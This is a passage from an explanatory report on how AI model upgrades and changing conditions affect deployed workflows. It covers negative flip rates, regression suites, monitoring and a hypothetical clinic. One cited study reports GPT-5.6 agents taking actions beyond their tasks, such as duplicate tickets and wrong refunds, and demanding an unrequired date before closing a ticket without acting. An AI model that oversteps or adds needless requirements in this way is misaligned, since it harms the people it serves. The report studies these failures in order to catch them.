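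A replacement model may also fail to produce output in the format a workflow needs. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Two of the 11 candidates failed early because they couldn't reliably produce the structured text the product needs. A third had the same fault until the team added examples to its prompt.

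Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Changing to Claude 4.5 Haiku cut the share of "I don't know" replies from 11.7% to 4.3% on Verint's own test questions, but raised it from 5.5% to 8.0% on a public set. The clinic therefore couldn't predict from somebody else's test whether a replacement model would escalate more patients or fewer.

A new model may also make fewer mistakes overall, but ones that are harder to catch. Suppose the old model got 4% of forms wrong and the clinic's code caught three-quarters of those errors, so 1% of requests went wrong. If the new model gets only 2% wrong but the code catches just a quarter of those errors, 1.5% of requests go wrong.

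Human reviewers can have the same problem. A pharmacist who has learned that the old model overlooks symptoms at the end of long messages will look there first, and she may not notice that the new model adds symptoms nobody mentioned. The studies of model replacement described here didn't measure this effect in people, but the clinic could do so by planting the new kind of error and seeing whether reviewers catch it.

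### Counting the new failures

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) gives the usual measure of this damage, the negative flip rate. It is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 requests through both models:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, and the negative flip rate is 2%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 60 cases in which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, those cases should split about evenly. The test statistic is (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20), or about 6.7, which gives a p-value near 0.01. The clinic can be fairly confident that the new model is better on average, but it would fail on 20 patients whose cases the old model got right.

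Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which here gives 20/950, or 2.1%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this method. The two figures differ more when the old model was often wrong, so a reader comparing studies has to check which one each study reports.

Some flips are just chance variation between runs. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites a comparison of coding agents on hard tasks in which a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail when researchers reran the same setup. The clinic should run the old model twice on the same requests. If the old model fails eight of the 950 cases it got right the first time, a good part of the 20 new failures may be noise.

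An average can also improve while an important group of patients does worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests come from patients who take six or more drugs. On those 100 requests, the upgrade fixes 2 errors and creates 14, so accuracy falls from 92% to 80%. On the other 900, it fixes 38 and creates 6, so accuracy rises from about 95% to 99%. The totals are still 40 and 20, so the upgrade passes the overall test. McNemar's test on the group of 100 this time favours the old model, with a p-value below 0.005.

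*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found a similar split in real results from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 500 graduate-level questions. GPT-5.5's average score was 2.3 percentage points higher, but its score on the 57 medical questions was 3.2 points lower. That is too few questions to conclude that GPT-5.5 was worse at medicine in general, though a medical firm would have good reason to test further. The clinic should choose its groups before the test, because if it checks 20 afterwards, at least one is likely to look worse by chance.

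### The first studies, from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changing models by giving the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the drop in working programs as evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same.

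Narayanan and Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the usual answer, not a loss of skill. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. Much of the drop in programming scores also came from formatting marks that the June version added around its code. A company that fed GPT-4's replies straight into another program would still have had a real failure, whether or not GPT-4 had become worse at writing code.

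Also in 2023, Ma, Yang and Kästner studied prompts for detecting toxic comments. They argued that ordinary regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after every change, needs rethinking for language models. Xu and Wu list the obstacles they identified: suppliers control the updates, small changes to a prompt matter, and outputs vary from run to run.

*MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff and colleagues, presents a method for reducing negative flips. The researchers found more of these flips in updates with only a small gain in average performance. They trained an adapter, a small component added to the new model, to preserve the old model's correct answers. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced negative flips by about 40%. A model's supplier could use this method, but a clinic that reaches the model over the internet can't, because it has no access to the model's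 parameters.

### Replacing the model in a fixed workflow

The largest comparison on business tasks is *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, published in July 2026 by the AI data company Toloka. Agents handled 711 tasks for airlines, restaurants, logistics firms and other businesses by reading policies, calling tools and changing records. Each agent tried every task five times, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in exactly the state experts had specified.

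With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 65.7% of runs. Two versions of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded in 62.0% and 57.0% with the same tools and instructions. Both also did worse than GPT-5.5 at the highest effort tested.

Toloka then had an AI model review the 123 comparisons in which GPT-5.5 had solved a task at least four times out of five and GPT-5.6 at most once. Only 30 comparisons went as strongly the other way. In 69 to 74 of the 123, depending on the round of review, GPT-5.6 had done more than the task required or written a wrong value. For example, it might open a second support ticket after correctly finishing the job. In one case it worked out that a traveller was owed $662 and then refunded $697. In another, a warehouse worker reported missing pay but couldn't remember the date of the shift. The policy didn't require a date, but GPT-5.6 asked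 for one and closed the ticket without submitting the correction. Only three or four cases were failures to find information.

Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that it can't rule out hidden changes to OpenAI's service in between. The result was unusual, because the other 11 upgrades Toloka tested on the same tasks all raised the average. A firm that expects the next model to be better will usually be right, but it would have been wrong about GPT-5.6.

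OpenAI reports the opposite result on Agents' Last Exam, a public benchmark, where Sol at low effort beat GPT-5.5 at high effort in an unchanged harness. Toloka also notes that Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. Both results may be correct, since many public tests reward an agent for reaching a solution, while Toloka also penalised any extra actions along the way. Toloka's rule is better for a clinic, because a duplicate renewal gives a patient more tablets than the prescriber intended.

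To find reliable changes in individual cases, Xu and Wu gave 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically reliable and the success rate had moved by at least 20 points. They compared three upgrades on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons the newer model did better on some questions and worse on others. On a test of following instructions exactly, upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. Such changes would probably be less common in easy work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave mixed results.

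Their data also show that testing each case only once can mislead. When they drew one run per model at random for the 300 instruction-following prompts, GPT-5.5 passed 42 that the other model failed and failed 19 that the other model passed. That is an apparent improvement of 7.7 points (McNemar's test, p-value of about 0.003), but over all 50 runs the improvement was 1.9 points.

On the same benchmark, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when small formatting errors didn't count. A person reading the replies might not notice the difference, but code that expects an exact format would fail more often.

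The effect of an upgrade can depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with people's. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement on one set of queries fell from 60.3% to 38.7% with a direct prompt, but rose slightly, from 50.4% to 51.4%, with a prompt that had the model work through a list of questions.

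With the direct prompt, that replacement caused negative flips in 28% of cases. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but agreement fell by more than 20 points, so it must be a share of all cases. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded almost half of the cases that its predecessor had graded correctly. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with the same prompt had a negative flip rate of only 2.3%. A small update can therefore cause few new errors, but the clinic would have to test it to find out.

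### When the old tuning still works

Other studies found that a harness developed with one model also helped another. *AutoSaddler* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to optimise a harness and then ran it with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's success rate on a set of agent tasks was 35.6% in the new harness, compared with 30.0% in the standard one. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a harness developed with one small model brought similar gains to two others, one of them from a different supplier.

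Verint had a similar experience with its prompt. Casey and colleagues tried rewriting it for one of the new models by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the prompt they had written for Claude 3 Haiku. They chose Qwen3-32B, the candidate that had needed formatting examples, as the main replacement. They estimated that it answered Verint's own questions correctly 9.8 percentage points more often than the old model, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

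So a good design isn't wasted when the model changes. But the clinic also needs to know how many cases the old model handled and the new one fails. *AutoSaddler* and *HarnessNet* compared a new model with and without the tuned harness but didn't count these cases, and Verint chose its replacement by overall rates.

How much work a change takes may depend on the supplier. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can run on their own computers, needed no changes to its harness for another model from the same family, but did for a model from a different family. The software comes with its tests so that each group can "re-certify" it with the model it uses.

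### What the old model leaves behind

An agent that keeps a history of its work can pass its habits to its successor. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model partway through long shopping, travel-planning and research tasks. A strong model that took over from a weak one completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks when given the full history and 29.9% when given a summary. Even with the summary, it did worse than when it had handled the whole sequence itself. In the shopping tasks, the strong model checked its work less often after inheriting the weak model's history.

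*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises testing a new model on the old memory and completely rebuilding the memory's search indexes. A test with an empty memory could miss the problem. The clinic's fixed pipeline mostly avoids this problem by treating each request separately, though clinic notes written with an earlier model's help could have a similar effect.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

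The simplest way to avoid an unwanted upgrade is to pin the model, which means naming an exact release in the code. Pinning gives the clinic time to test, but only until the supplier retires that release. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. At Verint, retirements have forced a change about once a year.

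Many developers don't use the notice they get. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models, and estimates that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs to live software, but 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing one of its services, only about 13% of the changes came late. However, that service also took more work to replace, which may have made developers plan ahead.

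The failure had been silent in about 8% of the migrations that reviewers confirmed. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code hid the error message. The clinic's specification already guards against this by requiring escalation whenever the model's reply is missing or garbled.

A pinned name also doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, including one that sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers without any change to the model's name. OpenAI warns that scores for its earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. For this reason, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision, so that an investigator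 can at least see which release the software requested.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the firm suspends the agent when the supplier releases a new version and keeps it suspended until it passes validation again. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers. Suspension makes sense if the release replaces the running model. But if the clinic's pinned version is still available, suspending the workflow would give pharmacists about 83 hours of extra work a month for little benefit.

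### Regression suites and side-by-side running

A regression suite is a set of recorded cases with known answers that the clinic reruns after each change. Chishti and colleagues recommend dividing it by type of risk and setting a pass mark for each type. In their example of software that writes programs, 95% of database code must pass its tests, but all structured output must have the right format. They tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output changed much more. The *Tutorial* also expects format to break more often than reasoning, and code can check format easily.

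The old model's answers aren't always the right standard. Liu and colleagues suggest deciding before the test which requirements to preserve, transform, add or retire. They also keep a separate category for tests that didn't run. In one of their trials, usage limits interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, and counting those as either passes or failures would have made the result meaningless.

Automatic marking is another limit, because Verint's best marker still accepted an estimated 38% of the wrong answers to the company's own questions. Casey and colleagues had people mark a sample and used the results to correct for the marker's errors. Without that correction, a new model could appear better just by making mistakes that the marker tends to miss.

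A regression suite also contains only old cases. The clinic can test current ones by running both models on live requests, sending the old model's results to the pharmacy and the new model's only to the log. Pharmacists again read only the disagreements. This works well when each request is a single message. It is less reliable in a conversation, because the patient answers the old model's questions and the new model might have asked different ones. An agent that changes records has a similar problem, since two agents can't both act on the same record without interfering with each other.

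The clinic could also keep both models and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested signals for predicting which cases would flip, such as the new model's confidence or the difference between the two models' probabilities. No signal worked best across all tasks and upgrades, and combining several rarely helped. Most of the signals also require access to the model's internals. The method might suit a clinic that runs its own models, but a clinic using a hosted model would lose the old version when the supplier retired it.

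### Gradual rollout and rollback

After these tests, the clinic can give the new model a small share of requests and increase it gradually. The early stages provide little evidence for a single clinic. If the new model handles 5% of 1,000 monthly requests and creates new failures in 2% of them, there is a 36% chance that none will occur in the first month. A software company with 500 clinics of that size would send the new model 25,000 requests in the same month and could expect about 500 new failures. The company would learn much more than a single clinic could, provided that the clinics noticed and reported the failures.

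To keep the option of rolling back, the clinic has to save the old model's prompt and settings and switch to the new model well before the old one's retirement date. If it waits until the old model's last week, it can roll back for only a few days.

Going back to the old model can also break requests that the new one handles correctly. In the example of 1,000 requests, it would remove the 20 new failures but bring back the 40 old ones. With Yu and colleagues' direct prompt, going from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 lost correct grades in 21.8% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade. If the 20 failures share a cause, such as a misread abbreviation, it may be better to keep the new model and escalate every message that contains that abbreviation.

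### What evidence carries over

The clinic doesn't have to restart certification each time it replaces the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is about vehicles and drones, but its approach also suits the clinic. The paper proposes specifying what each component may assume about its inputs and what requirements its outputs must meet, then checking those outputs independently. Evidence about the rest of the system remains useful as long as the new model's outputs meet the same specification.

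| Evidence from the first approval | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Keep the list of harms; add new kinds of mistake and estimate again how likely each one is |
| Permissions, such as the list of 40 drugs | Keep, if the code and its settings haven't changed |
| Tests of the code that fetches records and compares doses | Keep, but run the code on a sample of the new model's forms |
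| How well the model reads messages and notes | Measure again |
| Format, escalation rate and response time | Measure again |
| Success rate of the whole workflow, overall and for important groups | Measure again |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Measure again, with errors typical of the new model |

The code's tests need that extra sample because testers wrote the original forms with the old model in mind. Suppose the new model enters a dose as "10 mg, though she says she takes 20". If the code reads only the first number, it will match the dose to the record and miss the warning.

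Less evidence carries over for an agent. Its permissions still hold, but the order and number of its actions may change. An agent with permission to open support tickets could have made many of GPT-5.6's duplicates without breaking a rule. A limit on repeated actions, enforced in code, would carry over to the next model and stop some of these mistakes.

### Fifty workflows and three upgrades a year

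A firm with 50 workflows and three upgrades a year must do 150 requalifications a year. Pharmacists spent about 50 hours on the clinic's tests for each new model. If every workflow needed as much, the firm would spend 7,500 hours a year, more than four full-time jobs. Running the models would cost far less. Testing 1,000 cases on both the old and new models each time would take 300,000 runs a year, or $15,000 at an assumed five cents each.

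The firm can save most of the staff time by matching the tests to the risk. Suppose ten workflows could do serious harm and get the full 50 hours, 15 get ten hours, and 25 get an automatic test whose results take someone an hour to check. Each upgrade then takes 675 hours, and three upgrades take about 2,000.

The firm can save more by skipping upgrades. If it pins its models and changes them once a year, it needs 675 hours in total. Skipping a version doesn't necessarily make the eventual change much larger. In Xu and Wu's tests, going directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol reliably changed the results on 15% to 24% of questions, depending on the benchmark, while the single steps changed 12% to 24%. But the firm would wait longer for improvements, and a supplier with short retirement periods might force a second change in the same year.

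Some good models will fail by chance. If each requalification has a 5% chance of rejecting a model that is as good as the old one, 150 requalifications a year will produce seven or eight false alarms. Like Utah, the firm needs a rule for second attempts.

All of this assumes that the firm knows which workflows it has. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built for themselves and began using for sensitive work. Nobody could answer when someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would get the alert. Levy and Berger recommend registering each agent with an owner and a list of everything it depends on. If the list includes each model's retirement date, the firm can start testing before the model is shut down.

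## When cases, users or surroundings change

Pinning models and testing every replacement deals with only one source of change. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their models, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same. All four had passed their tests before launch but later became less accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls decline a risk rather than a certainty, although it cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets got worse over time.

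### Four kinds of change

The mix of cases can change. When the clinic takes on a nursing home, its software may handle each kind of patient as well as before but receive more of the difficult ones.

The right answer can also change while the cases stay the same. Suppose a new guideline says that patients on lisinopril need a kidney test every six months instead of every twelve. A renewal based on a nine-month-old test would have been correct before, but is now wrong. In the formula R = E[u(x)], this changes u, which records whether the workflow handled a case correctly, even though the software behaves as it did before. The clinic's regression suite wouldn't detect the problem, because its recorded answers follow the old guideline and the software still matches them. Someone has to read new guidelines and update the recorded answers.

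A model's predictions can also become less reliable when a disease changes. *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* simulated the use of a model that drew on past COVID-19 cases to predict which new infections would lead to hospitalisation or death. The model continued to rank patients by risk fairly well, but the share of its high-risk infections that led to either outcome fell from 15–22% in late 2020 and early 2021 to below 7% in the last six months of the data.

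Users can change what they tell the software, some innocently and others to get a particular result. A person who wants a certain drug can reword a request until it passes, then post the wording online. If ten of the clinic's 1,000 monthly requests are written to get past the checks and half succeed, the error rate rises by half a percentage point. A test on old requests can't measure this, because the patients who wrote them weren't trying to fool the software.

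From the first day, real users may also differ from the ones testers imagined. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models that received the full scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. AI-simulated patients scored better than the real people, and their scores predicted the human results poorly. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but newer models also lack any information that a patient leaves out. The clinic should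 therefore test with real messages wherever it can.

Finally, a tool or data source can change. A laboratory may start reporting results in different units, or nurses may begin recording new drugs in a free-text box that the clinic's code doesn't read. In Kopanitsa's study, declining performance was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. In the two acute-care systems, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The study can't prove that these gaps caused the decline, but they are a plausible cause and easy to count.

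### How the mix of cases changes the error rate

Suppose 95% of the clinic's requests are routine and 5% are complex, meaning the patient takes five to eight drugs. The software gets 0.5% of routine requests and 8% of complex ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 0.9%. If the nursing home raises the share of complex requests to 20%, the error rate becomes 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 8%, or 2.0%, even though the workflow hasn't changed.

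A certificate for "an error rate below 1%" would now be wrong, but one that gave the two rates separately would still be correct, and the clinic could use it to calculate the new average. The clinic could also work out in advance that, with these rates, the average stays at or below 1% as long as complex requests make up no more than about 6.7% of the total. The certificate could include that limit as a condition, and ordinary code could check it every day.

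Measuring the separate error rates takes more testing. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about 15 complex ones. If the clinic tested 300 complex requests and found 24 errors, it could be 95% confident that their error rate was between about 5% and 11%. If complex requests made up 20% of the total and the routine error rate were known, the overall error rate would be between 1.4% and 2.6%.

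This method handles a changed mix only if the error rate within each type stays the same. Nursing-home residents who take six drugs may be frailer than the clinic's other patients who take six, and their messages may come from a carer. A new guideline or a faulty data feed could also raise the error rate for every type of request. The clinic would then have to measure the rates again.

### The Epic sepsis model

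Accuracy can depend heavily on the setting, as hospitals learned from a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

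In the study, Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Different patients don't explain the whole gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. In his view, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. But a hospital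 needs warnings about the cases its clinicians have missed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests elsewhere, so the setting and the testing method both seem to matter.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the first at all four. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

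But the four systems could not have used the same alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to raise an alert at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients who reached those thresholds had sepsis. The results also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the laboratory's speed affects how many patients the model can help.

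Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops in hospital, where patients are often more complicated. If they are right, its accuracy at a hospital depends partly on the mix of cases there. They didn't report accuracy separately for the two types, though those figures would have helped a fifth hospital predict its own results. They advise each hospital to test the model locally.

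Performance can also change over time in one place. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied an algorithm that scores more than five million US veterans for their risk of death or hospitalisation within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or were hospitalised in that period fell from 18.3% for those scored in 2016 to 14.3% for those scored in 2020. Most of this fall occurred because these outcomes became less common among all the veterans, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the algorithm had kept its 2016 rates of hits and false alarms, that drop alone would have reduced the share to about 15%.

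The researchers found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018. Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans also used health services differently. The health service would therefore have learned little about the third and fourth years from two reassuring annual tests.

### Watching the inputs

The clinic can check incoming requests without knowing whether the software handled them correctly. Code can count missing fields, late test results, unusually long messages and new drug combinations, and calculate the share of complex patients. These checks detect changes quickly because they cover every request. With 1,000 requests a month, the clinic would expect about 50 complex ones, and the number would rarely exceed 65 by chance. The clinic would notice a rise to 200 well before the end of the first month.

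The clinic can't tell from input checks whether a change matters. A switch from "tablets" to "pills" in patients' messages may be harmless, but a new guideline can make hundreds of renewals wrong without changing the messages. The clinic still needs people to review some of the software's decisions.

### Reviewing a random sample

Software that works alone can't be checked for errors in the usual way. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals normally audit radiologists by comparing their reports, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the scan. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. The clinic could also check a random sample of the renewals its software sends out, as Utah plans to do in the last phase of its pilots.

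Small samples are weak evidence. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 50 renewals a month and catches every error in them. She has a 40% chance of finding at least one error in a month if the true error rate is 1%, and a 78% chance if it is 3%. A month with one error is quite likely at either rate, and even at 3% about one month in five will have none.

She can learn more by adding up the results over time. One common method is a CUSUM ("cumulative sum") chart. She starts at zero and each month adds the number of errors minus an allowance, here one. The total can't go below zero. If she finds one, two, one and two errors in four months, the total goes 0, 1, 1, 2, and an alarm set at two would go off in the fourth month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier uses of CUSUM charts to detect unusual inputs and to track the performance of clinical AI.

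Every alarm rule involves a compromise between speed and false alarms. These averages assume 50 reviews a month:

| When the alarm goes off | Time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 1% | Time to an alarm if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in a month | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Two or more errors in a month | 11 months | 2.2 months |
| CUSUM total reaches two | 4 years | 4 months |
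| CUSUM total reaches three | 15 years | 6 months |

With the last rule, a clinic that renews 1,000 prescriptions a month would send out about 180 wrong ones before the alarm, instead of the 60 it would have sent at the old error rate. Reviewing 300 renewals a month would find the problem much sooner but take a pharmacist 25 hours instead of about four. A less time-consuming improvement is to draw half of the 50 reviews from complex requests, where errors are more common, and weight the results by each type's share of all requests.

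An alarm also needs a planned response. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping the system, and finding the cause before retraining. The clinic could immediately review 300 renewals after a warning, and send every request to a pharmacist if the system is stopped.

### Waiting for outcomes

Patient outcomes are better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but they come late. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes were available within three days for a system that predicted transfers to intensive care. For a system that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks, and the system kept making predictions during that time.

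Serious outcomes may also be too rare to show a difference. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference could easily have been chance. The analysis included more than 9,000 patients, but detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, could take over 100,000, according to the paper. The invented clinic would need more than eight years to process that many requests.

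The software can also distort the outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and their definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. A false alert could therefore help create the record that makes it look correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

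### Continuous assurance

Levy and Berger propose running checks like these on a schedule for agents that office staff build themselves. Their framework starts with a dependency map, which lists everything an agent relies on, including its permissions and schedules. The firm uses this map to write a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that must hold before anyone treats the agent as fit for use. Software tests these conditions regularly and after any relevant change, classifies each failure and alerts the agent's owner. If the agent is important, the software also alerts an administrator, and the agent may be suspended.

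The clinic's contract might require that:

- the code can reach the patient records, and the newest laboratory result is less than a day old;
- a test patient's record comes back with every field in the right place;
- 20 sample messages produce correctly completed forms;
- the lead pharmacist still works there and has confirmed that the guidelines haven't changed.

The contract is meant to catch breakdowns early, especially those that let an agent keep producing plausible answers from old or missing data. Passing its checks would not prove that the next renewal is right. The contract also allows the answer "unknown", so if a supplier won't reveal a setting, the auditor should report that it couldn't check that setting.

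The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and gave it six scenarios, such as a missing source document or an agent without an owner. It reached the expected decision in all six, but Levy and Berger had written both the scenarios and the expected answers. They haven't measured how often it would miss real failures or raise false alarms. The auditor is also a language model with its own dependencies, so someone has to check it too.

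Regulators are still collecting ideas on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. The FDA asked for public comments on September 30, 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, inputs, clinical guidelines and user behaviour among the things that can affect a device's performance. In it, the FDA acknowledges that companies mostly test these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments."

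The agency asked which measures companies and hospitals use, how they balance automated monitoring with expert review, and what should trigger a closer look. It was most interested in methods already in wide clinical use. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The document was neither guidance nor a proposed rule, so it did not specify how many cases to review or the error rate at which a device must stop.

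### Escalating unfamiliar cases

Escalation could protect patients while the clinic waits for enough data. If the software sent every unfamiliar case to a clinician, a change in the patient population would create more work but few extra errors. This depends on the software detecting unfamiliar cases.

Many systems escalate when a score crosses a fixed threshold, but the risk that a score represents can change. When a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Kopanitsa tracked calibration with the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For a system that predicted when hospital patients would deteriorate, the slope fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 later. The system's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in those first six months. A hospital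 that monitored only the AUC would have seen little wrong, although a score at the threshold for calling a doctor no longer represented the same risk as in testing.

Models given a narrow task can also leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise mention, according to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). If a patient writes that she has been giving half her tablets to her sister, the clinic's model might record the drug and dose correctly, report no symptoms, and leave out the sharing. The clinic could test whether it catches more of these cases by separately asking the model an open question, such as whether anything in the message needs a pharmacist's attention.

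Zheng and colleagues propose that a component report "unknown" when its inputs don't meet the assumptions in its specification. A separate monitor would then switch control to a simpler system whose behaviour engineers have verified. For the clinic, the safe fallback is a pharmacist. Code can recognise some unfamiliar cases, such as a message in Spanish or a combination of drugs that never appeared in the tests, but not a new slang word for a symptom. The clinic therefore still needs to review some requests that seemed ordinary.

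More escalation also means more work. If the software escalates half of all complex requests, adding the nursing home would increase those escalations from 25 to 100 a month. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict how a busy reviewer would respond. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it. The modeled reviewer therefore lets more moderately risky drafts through unchecked. Although this result is not an observation, it suggests that the clinic should arrange extra pharmacist time before it takes on the nursing home.

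### Reviewers who become less attentive

Many firms depend on people to notice when an AI system gets worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

People's standards may loosen with practice. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. The reviewers' comments stayed just as specific and varied, so a manager who only read the comments wouldn't have noticed a change. The study didn't count missed bugs, so it doesn't show that reviewers became careless. The agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

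Experience can also change how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing Anthropic data, that new users let Anthropic's coding agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been watching for trouble instead of approving every action.

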